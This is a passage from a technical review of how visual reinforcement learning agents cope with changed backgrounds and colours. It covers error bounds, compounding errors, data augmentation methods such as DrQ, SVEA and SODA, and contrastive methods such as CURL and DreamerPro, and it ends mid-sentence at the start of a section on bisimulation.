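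### A bound on the loss, and what it omits

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding How to Reduce Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, derive an upper limit on the return that altered features can cost. For a fixed policy and a purely visual shift, the relevant part is

|J(test) − J(training)| ≤ L_r · L_π · ϱ · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ).

Here ϱ is the largest distance between an image's representation with and without the distractor. L_π is the most the action can change per unit of change in the representation, and L_r is the most the reward can change per unit of change in the action. The last factor is the sum of the discount weights over steps 0 to T, which is about 100 for a long episode with γ = 0.99. If ϱ = 0.1, L_π = 2 and L_r = 0.5, the distractor can reduce the reward by at most 0.1 per step and the discounted return by at most about 10 per episode.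 The complete theorem adds terms for changes in the physics and starting position, and for a limited number of training episodes.

The argument multiplies the distractor's effect on the representation, the representation's effect on the action, and the action's effect on the reward. But the proof in the full paper by Lyu and colleagues compares the two rewards in the same state at every step, which is valid only for the first step. After a different action, the walker is in a different position, and the rest of the episode differs as well.

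The distractor term is incomplete as a bound on what happens when the agent acts in the altered scene. The toy walker from the start of this report earns reward only for its posture, so L_r is zero and under the formula it should lose nothing, but it lost 400 points because of the brick wall. The walker's policy is random and the theorem assumes a deterministic one, but a deterministic walker can drift into a fall in the same way.

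Lyu and colleagues' other lemmas supply the missing part. Let d be the distance between the states reached with and without the distractor, L_a the most the next state can change per unit of action, and ν the most by which one step can multiply an existing distance. Then

d(next) ≤ ν · d + L_a · L_π · ϱ.

If ν is 0.9, the distance never exceeds ten times the push from a single step. If ν is 1.1, the limit after 100 steps is about 138,000 times that push, too large to be informative. The corrected bound needs another term for the reward lost through this drift, and that term can be far larger than the original one.

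The bound also assumes that the physics is smooth, meaning that a small change in state or action has a limited effect on what follows. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when a robot falls. The bound makes a similar assumption about the policy, that the ratio of the change in action to the change in representation has an upper limit. They checked this by plotting the two changes for 10,000 pairs of states and drawing a line whose slope was the largest ratio. Any finite set of distinct points has a largest ratio, so the check could hardly have failed. Ordinary neural networks do satisfy the assumption, but how high the limit is matters more than whether there is one.

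The gap can be small even when ϱ is large, because a policy that ignores the altered components of the representation loses nothing. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the gap can be small only if ϱ is small, since they regard ϱ as the only controllable factor, but an upper bound doesn't imply this. ϱ also has no natural scale. Multiplying every representation by ten and dividing the policy's first weights by ten makes ϱ ten times larger without changing any action.

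In Lyu and colleagues' results for the walker's standing task, DrQ's representations moved less than those of two stronger methods, SVEA and PIE-G, but its actions changed more under hard colour shifts and hard video backgrounds. They therefore suggest comparing methods by how much their actions change. The theory does better on that measure, since the methods known to generalize well mostly changed their actions least across walking and three other tasks.

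### How small errors grow over an episode

Suppose that each step carries a 2% chance of a fatal action, such as a stumble from which the walker cannot get up. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one fatal action in 100 steps is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Over the control suite's 1,000 steps, a fall is practically certain. If every step before the fall earns 1 point, the expected return is about 50 out of 1,000, even though 98% of actions are correct. The walker would have an even chance of surviving the whole episode only if fewer than 0.07% of its actions were fatal.

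The standard result comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. If the learner errs with a small probability ε at each step, its total loss over H steps can grow in proportion to εH², because a mistake can happen at any step and spoil all the steps that remain. With one fatal error per 10,000 steps, the expected loss is about 0.5 points in a 100-step episode but 48 in a 1,000-step episode, so a tenfold increase in length raises the loss almost a hundredfold.

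*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this growth without further assumptions, even if the learner can interact with the environment. In states it has never visited, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where its own actions lead. The result also applies to visual shifts if we treat the agent in the clean scene as the expert and the same agent in front of the altered background as the learner. ε is then the probability that the new background changes the action.

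Errors don't have to compound if the agent can recover. A walker that takes the wrong action in 2% of steps but always regains its balance at the next correct action still earns about 980 points. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that compounding is avoidable when the policy and the physics together are incrementally stable, meaning roughly that the effects of small disturbances die out. A value of ν below 1 is a simple case. The same paper proves that errors can compound when the learner doesn't know the dynamics well enough to guarantee stability, and that expert data covering enough situations can prevent this compounding.

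Another way to provide such data is DAgger, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes as a standard method. The learner acts, an expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. Reinforcement learning already provides some of this benefit, because an agent stumbles often while it learns and can practise recovering. But a walker trained in a clean scene has practised only in front of the grey wall. When it stumbles in front of bricks, it must respond correctly to an image in which both the posture and the background are unfamiliar.

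### Telling the explanations apart

If a policy uses the background as information, changing the background should change its behaviour in a predictable direction. *When Listening Becomes Easier*, a 2026 paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, tests this. In training, task A always appears with visual cue A, and task B with cue B. The test swaps the cues, so a policy that relies on them attempts the wrong task. The paper's shortcut rate is the percentage of test episodes in which this happens. Other failures do not count towards it.

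*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) applies such a test to simulated robot arms, with the camera's viewpoint as the cue. After the swap, one of the models it compares never completed the requested task and scored 0.65 for following the viewpoint. Unfamiliarity alone would not make a robot carry out the task previously paired with that viewpoint. These robots learned to follow instructions, so the result does not show how often pixel-based reinforcement learning agents make the same mistake. The scoreboard experiment in *Sonic* is closer to that setting, but blacking out the scoreboard is a less specific test than showing the wrong time and checking whether the agent acts as if it were correct.

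Accumulation is harder to isolate because it magnifies errors from either source. One approach is to compare an agent's actions on a fixed set of states with its return when it acts freely. Lyu and colleagues measured actions on fixed states by recording episodes in the clean scene and then changing only the backgrounds or colours. This shows how much the distractor changes each action, but it excludes the states the agent would reach through its own mistakes.

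The toy walker performs much worse in front of bricks than tests on recorded states would indicate. On states recorded in front of the grey wall, its brick-wall policy chooses the right action 82% of the time, because the walker is upright in nine states out of ten. When it acts in front of bricks, it tips more often, sees more of the images it handles badly, and chooses the right action only 50% of the time. The return estimated from the recorded states is about 820, but the actual return is 500.

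Lyu and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate in this way for DrQ, but their measurements along clean episodes cannot confirm it. Restoring the clean background partway through an altered episode would test this more directly. If the walker soon regains its normal gait, its mistakes were recoverable and the altered images caused the continuing loss. If it stays on the floor, the early errors had already put it in a state from which its policy could not recover.

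## Does training on altered images help?

A policy depends less on the background if the background varies independently of the task during training. Data augmentation creates such variation without changing the simulator, by editing the recorded images before the network learns from them. Weak augmentation makes small edits, such as shifting the image by a few pixels, while strong augmentation changes how the image looks, for example by blending in a photograph.

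Every augmentation rests on an assumption about the task. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, state it as

Q(f(s, ν), a) = Q(s, a),

where s is the observation, f is the edit and ν holds its random settings, such as the size of a shift. The edit must leave the value of every action unchanged. Repainting the wall behind the walker meets this condition. Mirroring the image does not, because the walker earns its reward for moving forwards, and in a mirrored image "forwards" points the other way.

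### Why small shifts speed up learning

Pixel-based agents learn from little data. Kostrikov and colleagues estimate the amount at 10,000 to 100,000 recorded steps from a few hundred episodes, few enough for a network to overfit. They trained SAC using five encoders with 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, and the larger ones did worse. All five were mediocre on the walking task.

To fix this, they padded each 84 by 84 image with four pixels on every side, copied from the edge, and then cut out a random 84 by 84 window. This shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction, so one recorded image can appear in 81 positions, all with the same correct Q-values. The program draws a new shift each time it takes an image from memory, but the agent acts on unshifted images. With this change alone, the five encoders performed about equally well, and walking clearly improved.

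Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) introduced RAD in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*. They compared ten ways of altering images and found that random crops and random shifts helped most. They applied the same alteration to every frame in a stack, since cropping each frame differently would look like movement. After 500,000 steps of the walking task, SAC scored 42 on unaltered images and 918 with RAD. SAC scored 948 when given positions and velocities instead of images, so RAD removed nearly all of the disadvantage of learning from pixels on this task.

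DrQ, the method from Kostrikov and colleagues, also uses shifts to steady the numbers that the critic learns from. The critic has no table of correct Q-values. It builds a target from the reward it has just received and its own estimate for the next step, a practice called bootstrapping. DrQ averages that estimate over K shifted copies of the next observation s′:

y = r + γ · (1/K) · Σₖ Q(f(s′, ν′ₖ), a′ₖ).

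Each a′ₖ is the action that the actor chooses for that copy. DrQ then compares the target with the critic's predictions for M shifted copies of the current observation:

loss = (1/M) · Σₘ (Q(f(s, νₘ), a) − y)².

The standard version uses two copies of the current observation and two of the next. Suppose the reward is 0.8, γ is 0.99, and the copies of the next observation get values of 80 and 84, which average 82. The target is then 0.8 + 0.99 · 82 = 81.98. If the critic predicts 79 and 85 for the copies of the current observation, their average is almost exactly right, but each prediction is off by about 3, so the loss is about 9. Training therefore pulls the two predictions towards each other, which makes the critic less sensitive to where the picture is in the frame.

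None of this prepares the agent for a new background. If the walker is in front of a grey wall, shifting the image still leaves a grey wall. In the toy example at the start of this report, shifting would leave the two brick rows of the policy table as unconstrained as before. Laskin and colleagues present attention maps in which an agent trained with random crops concentrates on the walker's body and ignores the rest of the scene. But these maps only show how the agent responds to familiar scenes, and test scores don't suggest that it also ignores unfamiliar surroundings. In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) trained agents in the clean walking scene and then tested them with its colours randomized. RAD's score fell from 883 to 400 and DrQ's from 892 to 520.

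Weak augmentation has nonetheless become routine. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* appeared in 2020, and *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) listed six visual reinforcement learning algorithms that had weak augmentation as an essential component.

### Stronger edits and unstable learning

Random convolution passes the image through a single convolutional layer with random weights. This changes colours and textures but leaves objects roughly where they were. Random overlay, which Hansen and Wang introduced in the same paper as the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, blends the observation o with an unrelated picture p:

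overlay(o) = (1 − α) · o + α · p.

They set α to 0.5 and take the pictures from Places, a collection of 1.8 million photographs of scenes. A black pixel with value 0 under a photo pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.4. The photograph covers both the walker and the wall and halves the contrast between them, so the agent has to find a faint body in a cluttered picture. *Spectrum Random Masking* (2022) instead splits an image into spatial frequencies, which are its coarse and fine patterns, and randomly removes some of them.

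Applying such edits everywhere, as RAD and DrQ do with shifts, can severely impair training. Adding random convolution lowered DrQ's training score on the walking task from 892 to 560 and RAD's from 883 to 260. Hansen and colleagues attribute these drops to two problems.

One problem is that editing the next observation adds noise to the target, which then depends on which edit the program drew. The same step of the same episode might have a target of 80 under one photograph and 55 under another, although nothing about the walker has changed. Actor-critic methods such as SAC have a second source of noise, because the actor also chooses the next action from the edited image. Q-learning is already fragile because it combines neural networks, bootstrapping and data from older versions of the policy, a combination known to make estimates diverge.

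Hansen and colleagues call the other problem over-regularization. Learning to act in one clean scene is already hard, and a network that must also fit thousands of altered versions may fit none of them well. They compared the Q-values that fully trained DrQ agents gave each image before and after various edits. Random convolution, overlay and affine jitter (random geometric distortion) changed the Q-values substantially, and even the small shifts that DrQ had trained with changed them somewhat.

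Bootstrapping turns a small misfit into a large one. Suppose that the critic's outputs for edited images always settle 0.1 below their targets. Each target already contains the shortfall from the next step, which contains the shortfall from the step after that, and so on. The total error is

0.1 · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible Q-value is 100, so the critic would be wrong by a tenth of its range. If the targets came from clean images that the critic could fit, the error on edited images would stay at 0.1. These figures are invented, and a real misfit would vary from image to image.

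### SVEA: a clean target and two predictions

SVEA (stabilized Q-value estimation under augmentation), the method that Hansen and colleagues propose, keeps strong edits out of the target. Each update proceeds as follows:

1. Take a recorded step from memory, consisting of the observation s, the action a, the reward r and the next observation s′.
2. Update the actor using the clean observation s.
3. Compute the target q = r + γ · Q′(s′, a′) from the clean next observation. Q′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps targets from jumping about.
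4. Make a strongly augmented copy of s, called s_aug.
5. Have the critic predict the value of action a for both s and s_aug, and move both predictions towards q.
6. Move the slow copy a little towards the current critic.

The critic's loss is

α · (Q(s, a) − q)² + β · (Q(s_aug, a) − q)²,

where α and β are weights, usually ½ each. If the target is 82 and the critic predicts 81 for the clean image and 60 for the augmented one, the loss is ½ · 1 + ½ · 484 = 242.5. Nearly all of it comes from the augmented image, so the main effect of the update is to raise that prediction towards the clean target. "Clean" here still allows for small random shifts, which SVEA applies to every image.

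The actor never trains on strongly augmented images, so it can benefit from them only through the encoder it shares with the critic. The critic's loss does not guarantee that benefit, because it requires equal Q-values for the recorded action but not equal representations. Two different representations can give that action the same Q-value and still lead the actor to different actions.

Hansen and colleagues switched the parts of SVEA on and off in the walking task. Every version below except the first uses random convolution.

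| Version | Training scene | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ, shifts only | 892 | 520 |
| Augmented predictions, augmented target | 560 | 569 |
| Augmented predictions, clean target | 596 | 569 |
| Clean and augmented predictions, augmented target | 872 | 605 |
| Clean and augmented images for predictions, target and actor | 927 | 599 |
| SVEA: clean and augmented predictions, clean target | 833 | 760 |

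The results only partly fit the noisy-target explanation. Cleaning the target without adding clean predictions hardly improved training, but adding clean predictions restored it even when the target remained noisy. In this task, over-regularization seems to have harmed training more than noisy targets did. The clean target helped in the recoloured scenes, where SVEA scores 155 points higher than the version with an augmented target. But each score is a mean of only five runs, and these two have standard deviations of nearly 150, so even that advantage is uncertain.

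Across six kinds of augmentation and five tasks, SVEA learned faster than DrQ with the same augmentation in 27 of 30 cases. DrQ could catch up by averaging over more augmented copies, but this took about six times the computing time.

### SODA: separate training for the policy and the encoder

SODA (soft data augmentation), an earlier method from Hansen and Wang, goes further and trains the actor and critic only on clean images. It uses strong augmentation only in a separate task, run between reinforcement learning updates, that trains their encoder to give an augmented image much the same representation as the original.

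The encoder processes the augmented image, and two small networks turn the result into a list of 100 numbers, z. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, with its own small network, turns the clean image into another list, z*. The program scales both lists to length 1 and minimizes the squared distance between them:

loss = ‖ z/‖z‖ − z*/‖z*‖ ‖².

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they point in opposite directions. This training task runs after every second reinforcement learning update. After training, the agent keeps only the encoder and the policy.

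An encoder that gave every image the same representation would achieve a perfect loss but be useless. To avoid this, Hansen and Wang rely on the slowly updated copy of the encoder, which earlier work found makes such solutions unstable, and on the reinforcement learning updates, which require representations that distinguish different postures.

SODA's objective is stricter than SVEA's in one respect, because it compares representations rather than a single Q-value. But it compares the representations only after the extra networks have processed them, so the actor may still receive somewhat different inputs for the clean and augmented images.

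### Scores on recoloured scenes and videos

In 2021, Hansen and colleagues produced the scores that made these methods standard comparisons. They trained every agent for 500,000 frames and then ran the benchmark's zero-shot tests. The table averages their results over five tasks, two of which use the walker.

| Method | Random colours | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 568 | 521 | 106 |
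| DrQ | 603 | 578 | 139 |
| SODA, random convolution | 850 | 583 | not reported |
| SODA, overlay | 826 | 810 | 442 |
| SVEA, random convolution | 895 | 687 | not reported |
| SVEA, overlay | 889 | 848 | 468 |

The easy test plays a video behind the body, and the hard test also replaces the floor. SVEA trained with overlays scored more than three times as high as DrQ on the hard videos, but its score was still almost 50% lower than on the easy ones. On the walking task, it scored only 377 on the hard videos.

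Strong augmentation mattered even more for Vision Transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. With a small transformer as its encoder, DrQ scored 920 on the walking task in training and 94 with random colours. SVEA, with the same kind of encoder, scored 918 in training and 877 with random colours. A user could not have predicted from the training scores which agent would fail when the colours changed.

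Hansen and colleagues also tested SVEA on a simulated robot arm in 25 scenes with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. SVEA with random convolution succeeded 89% of the time at reaching a mark, compared with 60% for DrQ, and 48% of the time at pushing a cube, compared with 26%. Adding random convolution directly to DrQ reduced its success at pushing to 13%, even in the training scene. At reaching, the agent trained this way did better in the altered scenes (77%) than in the training scene (59%). Hansen and colleagues suggest that the plain scene was unfamiliar to this agent because it had learned only from augmented images.

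### Do overlays give away the test?

An overlay puts a natural photograph over the scene, and the video tests put natural footage behind the body. Hansen and Wang took the idea of video backgrounds from earlier work, but they published the overlay together with the benchmark containing those tests. A high video score may therefore show that the designers anticipated the test, rather than that the agent can cope with new backgrounds in general.

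The scores give this objection considerable support. On random colours, SVEA did slightly better with random convolution than with overlays in all five tasks, by between 2 and 11 points. On easy videos, it did better with overlays in all five, by an average of 161 points. With random convolution, SODA averaged 850 on recoloured scenes, about 250 points above DrQ, but only 583 on videos, where DrQ scored 578. Training the encoder to ignore drastic changes of colour and texture had therefore given it almost no advantage on moving footage. In both walker tasks, SVEA with random convolution even did worse on the easy videos than DrQ with small shifts.

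Hansen and colleagues likewise expect SVEA to generalize when its augmentations are varied enough to overlap with the changes in the test. On that account, augmentation works by covering the test conditions in advance, so its success depends on how well somebody guessed them.

Overlays also help on tests that don't resemble them, though. SVEA trained with overlays averaged 889 on random colours, compared with DrQ's 603, even though recoloured scenes contain no photographs. Overlays also differ from the video tests in that the blended picture covers the body as well as the background. The agents saw none of the test footage during training, so the protocol is still zero-shot in the strict sense that Kirk and colleagues use.

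Training with overlays seems to give agents a real but limited tolerance for visual changes, which is greatest when the changes resemble the overlays. A more demanding evaluation would fix the augmentation before anyone chose the test changes, then report results separately for changes that do and do not resemble it.

### Colour cutout in KAGE-Bench

KAGE-Bench comes closer to such an evaluation, because its designers did not build the test scenes around any particular augmentation. Cherepanov and colleagues took eight of the pairs on which plain PPO had failed worst and retrained it with colour cutout, which covers a random part of each training image with a randomly coloured patch. The returns in the altered scenes were as follows:

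| Change at test time | Plain PPO | PPO with colour cutout |
|---|---|---|
| Black background becomes noise | −1,979 | −304 |
| Black background becomes purple | −1,489 | −261 |
| Seven shapes that match the controlled figure | −618 | −191 |
| Four coloured lights | −757 | −535 |
| Higher brightness | −632 | −323 |
| Hue rotated by 180 degrees | −856 | −683 |
| Bright light at the centre of the image | −1,071 | −577 |
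| Course turns from cyan to red | −280 | −605 |

Colour cutout helped on seven of the eight pairs. The two backgrounds improved most, although a flat patch does not look like noise. All the agents with colour cutout completed the course in training, with returns of about −12, but in the altered scenes their success rate fell to 34% with the matching shapes, 23% with the four lights and 3% with the rotated hue.

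Part of the improvement may come from more reliable training. Plain PPO's success rate in the training scenes was between 60% and 95%, apparently because some of its ten runs never learned the game. Those failed runs also lower its test averages, but by far too little to explain the gains on the two backgrounds.

Colour cutout made performance on the red course much worse. Success fell from 86% to 32% under plain PPO, and from 100% to 4% with the augmentation, possibly because random patches teach the agent to ignore areas of unfamiliar colour, which hurts performance when the platforms themselves change colour. Cherepanov and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the result shows that an augmentation can protect against one visual shift and increase the damage from another.

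### Why four other methods never learned the game

Cherepanov and colleagues also tried DrQ, SVEA, the contrastive method CURL, and PPO with crop-and-resize augmentation. All four had success rates of about 1% even in the training scenes. The agents never learned the game, so these runs can't show whether the methods help with visual shifts such as a new background.

Their explanation is that the game depends on exact positions on the screen. The agent must judge its distance from a cliff and time its jumps, and cropping changes those positions or even removes the controlled figure from the image. The PPO results support this, since agents trained without trouble on colour cutout, which leaves positions unchanged, but failed with crop-and-resize.

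The case is weaker for DrQ, SVEA and CURL. Unlike PPO, these methods learn from stored experience, and they ran as separate implementations connected to the game through a software wrapper. Cherepanov and colleagues report no run of the same algorithms without augmentation, so the failure could come from the shifts, the learning algorithm or settings tuned for other tasks. A plain shift also moves the figure and the platforms together, so the distance between them stays the same unless something leaves the frame. Running SAC or DQN on the game without augmentation would show whether the shifts caused the failure.

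### Newer recipes, and one without augmentation

Later work tried to improve on SVEA's indirect training of the actor. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) argues that an assumption in SVEA limits it to edits of colour and texture. The paper's method, SADA, also uses augmentation in the actor's training, but selectively, with the aim of keeping training stable. It extends to geometric edits such as rotations and shifts, which is useful mainly when the camera moves.

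SimGRL, from *A Simple Framework for Generalization in Visual RL under Dynamic Scene Perturbations* (2024), addresses moving backgrounds. It encodes each frame separately before combining them, and it shifts the overlaid picture from frame to frame so that the false background moves. This may well help with videos, but it also makes the augmentation more like the standard test, which strengthens the objection that the augmentation anticipates the test. Lee and Hwang (2025) instead use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to guide the augmentation.

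Batra and Sukhatme (2025) question whether augmentation is needed. In *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, they train an encoder to store aspects of a scene, such as colour and posture, in separate parts of the representation. An associative memory then maps unfamiliar values of each part to values known from training. If only the wall's colour is new, the part that describes posture should reach the policy unchanged.

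They report zero-shot generalization with this design, which would mean that it can be achieved without altered training images. Besides clean training data, the method still needs the assumption that the encoder can separate the scene into parts that remain meaningful when one of them changes. Whether this assumption is safer than guessing a suitable augmentation depends on the shift. A new wall colour fits it well, but a video full of moving figures may not correspond to a new value of any feature the encoder learned.

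## Do contrastive representations ignore the background?

Contrastive learning gives the encoder a training task that needs no rewards. The encoder learns to give two views of the same image, such as two crops, representations that are more similar to each other than to those of other images. Whether it learns to ignore the background depends on what the two views have in common.

### How CURL works

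Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, added such a task to SAC. Each update proceeds as follows:

1. Take a batch of observations from memory, each a stack of three frames of 100 by 100 pixels.
2. Cut two random 84 by 84 crops from every observation, with the same crop position for all the frames in a stack.
3. Pass one crop through the query encoder to get a vector q, the query. Pass the other through the key encoder to get a vector k, the key.
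4. Compare each query with every key in the batch, and compute a loss that is low when each query is most similar to the key from its own observation.
5. Adjust the query encoder to reduce this loss. SAC's own loss adjusts the same encoder, and the agent acts on its output.
6. Move the key encoder a little towards the query encoder: θ_k ← m·θ_k + (1 − m)·θ_q. Here θ_k and θ_q are the weights of the two encoders and m is a number such as 0.95. The key encoder changes in no other way.

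The loss in step 4 is called InfoNCE. For a single query it is

L = −ln [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / (exp(qᵀWk₊) + Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ)) ].

The positive, k₊, is the key from the same observation as q. The negatives, kᵢ, are the K − 1 keys from the other observations in a batch of K. W is a learned square matrix, and qᵀWk is a single number that scores how similar a query and a key are. The fraction is the probability of picking the right key, so the loss is zero when that probability is 1. (The CURL paper omits the minus sign, which *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) includes.)

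CURL scored 902 after 500,000 steps of the clean walking task. Its crops probably account for most of the gain over plain SAC, since RAD did about as well with crops and no contrastive loss.

### A background can solve the matching task

Suppose a batch contains 128 observations, each with a different background. An encoder that gives every image the same representation picks the right key with probability 1/128, so its loss is ln 128, or about 4.85.

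Now take an encoder that records only the background. Two 84 by 84 crops of a 100 by 100 image always share an area of at least 68 by 68 pixels, so both show much of the same background. If the right key scores higher than every other key by s, the loss is

ln(1 + 127·e^(−s)),

which is 0.62 for s = 5 and 0.006 for s = 10. The loss is close to zero, although the representation does not show whether the walker is upright or lying on the floor.

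An encoder that records only the posture can do equally well if all 128 postures are different. But walking repeats postures. If the batch contains 16 postures with eight observations of each, a posture-only encoder cannot tell the right key from seven others, and its loss cannot fall below ln 8, or about 2.08. Recording the background as well would remove this remaining loss. Negatives that are really equivalent to the positive are called false negatives, and *MInCo* (2025) describes them as an unsolved problem for contrastive reinforcement learning.

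Contrastive learning discourages the encoder from using a feature that varies independently between the two views. If each crop had a new random background, an encoder that still matched crops by background would often choose the wrong key. If one wrong key scored 10 and all the others, including the right one, scored 0, the loss would be about 10, twice the loss from guessing.

Even then, the representation can contain the background. The loss depends on q only through qᵀWk, so W can assign zero weight to the components of q that encode the background. Those components remain in q, which the actor and critic receive.

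In a clean scene, all 128 observations have the same background, so encoding it does not help with the matching. But training never includes a different background, so the loss does not limit how much the representation can change when one appears at test time.

### CURL's scores with distractors

Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues (2021) report the fullest results for CURL on the Distracting Control Suite in *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models*. They ran the published code with ten random seeds for 500,000 steps and tested each agent on 100 episodes. The distractions were present in training, with the camera, colours and background all changing. The hard level uses 60 training videos and camera and colour scales of 0.3. It is included in the suite's code, but the original paper reports no results for it.

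| Distractions | SAC with RAD, mean of six tasks | CURL, mean of six tasks | CURL, walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 836 | 859 | 937 |
| Easy | 270 | 391 | 678 |
| Medium | 89 | 223 | 328 |
| Hard | not reported | 95 | 119 |

CURL did better than crops alone under distraction but still lost more than half its score at the easy level. The RAD scores come from Stone and colleagues, who used different code and five seeds, so the size of CURL's advantage is approximate.

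When video backgrounds were the only distraction, CURL averaged 593 on 30 unseen videos after training with two videos, and 525 after training with 60. Most of that drop comes from one task, catching a ball in a cup, where the score fell from 580 to 220. The ball and cup are tiny, so nearly all of the image is background. The extra training videos made almost no difference on the other five tasks. The drop fits the calculation above, because more varied backgrounds are more useful for matching, but the experiment did not examine what the encoder recorded.

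After training with 60 videos, the walker still scored 750 on unseen ones, about 80% of its clean score. In the worst case, the contrastive loss permits an encoder that represents only the background, but this result shows that CURL didn't learn one. SAC's loss also trains the encoder, and predicting reward requires information about the body.

*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trained CURL and seven other methods in fixed scenes, then tested them zero-shot after changing the scenes' appearance. The experiments used five seeds and a simplified CURL with one encoder for both crops. CURL learned quickly in training but did not perform satisfactorily in the altered scenes. In robot-hand tasks, where CURL was added to the algorithm VRL3, both CURL and VRL3 alone struggled with new visual conditions.

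The 2021 scores are still in use. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) include CURL in their comparison on the Distracting Control Suite in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, but they copy the easy-level score of 391 instead of rerunning the method.

### Views with different alterations

The most direct way to make the views differ is to alter each one strongly. Random convolution, for example, prevents the encoder from matching the views by colour, but it preserves shapes in both, including those in the background. The encoder may also lose colour information that the task needs.

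Overlaying photographs does not fully hide the original background. If the program blends a different photograph into each view at half strength, the photographs do not help with matching, but the original image remains in both views at half contrast. A video playing behind the walker during training can therefore still identify the pair. This problem does not arise when an agent trains in a clean scene, because the original background is the same in every image and only the photographs vary. SODA works in this setting without negatives, and Dr. G, a world model, adds contrastive losses.

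### Views separated in time

A temporal objective matches the agent's representation at one moment to a later observation, so it favours encoding features that help identify the correct later observation. If the background were a new random picture at every step, the current picture would not help predict the next one, and the objective would not favour encoding it.

A smoothly moving video is different because each frame resembles the next. Srivastava and colleagues trained their temporal method, CoRe, on batches of 32 sequences with 32 steps each, or 1,024 observations, for which the chance loss is ln 1,024, about 6.93. If each sequence has a different still background, encoding it identifies the sequence but not the step, which can lower the loss to ln 32, about 3.47. If the representation records the direction of motion, a moving video can identify the step too and bring the loss close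 to zero. A temporal objective can therefore reward the encoder more for recording a moving background than a still one.

In practice, CoRe performed much better than CURL with moving backgrounds. It averaged 586, 480 and 307 at the three levels in the table above. With video backgrounds alone, it averaged about 855 on unseen videos after training with 60 videos, compared with CURL's 525. When Srivastava and colleagues added a layer that could mask individual pixels, the layer learned to remove much of the background.

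CoRe's results do not come from its contrastive loss alone. It also learns to predict the reward and the action that led from one state to the next, and a background video helps with neither. Without these two tasks, it did significantly worse. It also needs a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step. Scores fell when three stacked frames replaced this network, although adding recurrence to CURL raised its score at the medium level only from 223 to 232. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a recurrent summary changes gradually, so predictions for neighbouring steps are similar and serve as hard negatives, which are wrong answers that are difficult to tell from the right one.

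The choice of negatives also affects whether the encoder ignores the background. If they all come from the same episode as the positive, a still background is identical in every comparison and does not help with matching. CoRe did as well or better with such negatives on every task tested except reaching, where an arm must move to a target that stays fixed throughout the episode. Because the target is also identical in every comparison, this loss does not reward the encoder for representing it.

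Dreamer is a world model that normally learns by reconstructing its images. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) tested a version with a temporal objective, which matches the current state and planned actions to patches of a later image. With colour videos in the background, this version outperformed ordinary Dreamer on all three tasks, over three seeds and a million steps.

Li also tried a temporal objective without negatives, which predicts the representation of a later image. It was competitive in clean scenes but failed on all three tasks when coloured balls bounced around in the background. Li hypothesises that the model could predict well by encoding the balls' motion. This is plausible because bouncing balls are easy to predict, but Li measured only returns. Training a small network to decode the balls' positions from the representation would test the hypothesis. The same test would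 be useful for Li's contrastive version, because predictable balls can also help to identify a later image.

### Prototypes in place of negatives

*DreamerPro* (Deng, Jang and Ahn, 2021) compares images with 2,500 learned reference vectors, called prototypes, instead of with each other. A slowly updated copy of the encoder assigns each image to prototypes, and an extra calculation spreads the images evenly among them. The encoder is trained to predict the assignment from another view of the same image, and Dreamer's recurrent state is trained to predict it too. The model no longer has to reproduce every pixel, so it can drop fine detail that does not affect the assignment.

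The background can still affect the representation. Deng and colleagues set the number of prototypes equal to the number of images in a batch, so spreading the images evenly across the prototypes pushes them apart much as negatives would. The two views of each image differ only by a small random shift and show the same background. Predicting from the recurrent state favours content that the model can carry forward from earlier frames, which includes a smoothly moving background video.

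Temporal predictive coding (TPC) is a contrastive world model that matches views across time. It was tested with driving videos in the background, using separate videos for training and testing, three runs per task and a million steps.

| Method | Mean of six tasks, videos | Walker running, clean | Walker running, videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 62 | 737 | 35 |
| TPC | 453 | 222 | 161 |
| DreamerPro | 562 | 784 | 394 |

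DreamerPro had the best average, but its running score was still only half what it was in the clean scene. Removing either of its two predictions reduced performance.

For the video tests, Deng and colleagues also increased the weight of reward prediction to 1,000 in all three models, to make them extract more task-relevant information. Dreamer still failed, so the higher weight was not enough by itself, but DreamerPro's score can't be credited to prototypes alone. Bisimulation methods use reward more directly, to define which states count as similar.

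## Do bisimulation representations ignore the background?

If the walker has the same posture in front of two different walls, the same actions lead to the same rewards. Bisimulation methods train the encoder to give two such images the same representation, and to separate images only as far as their rewards and futures differ. An exact bisimulation metric would ignore the background completely. Agents learn only an approximation, and the largest comparison so far suggests that training towards the metric adds little.

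### A distance built from rewards

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. This test is too strict for continuous control, where a tiny difference in reward is enough to separate two states. A bisimulation metric replaces it with a distance:

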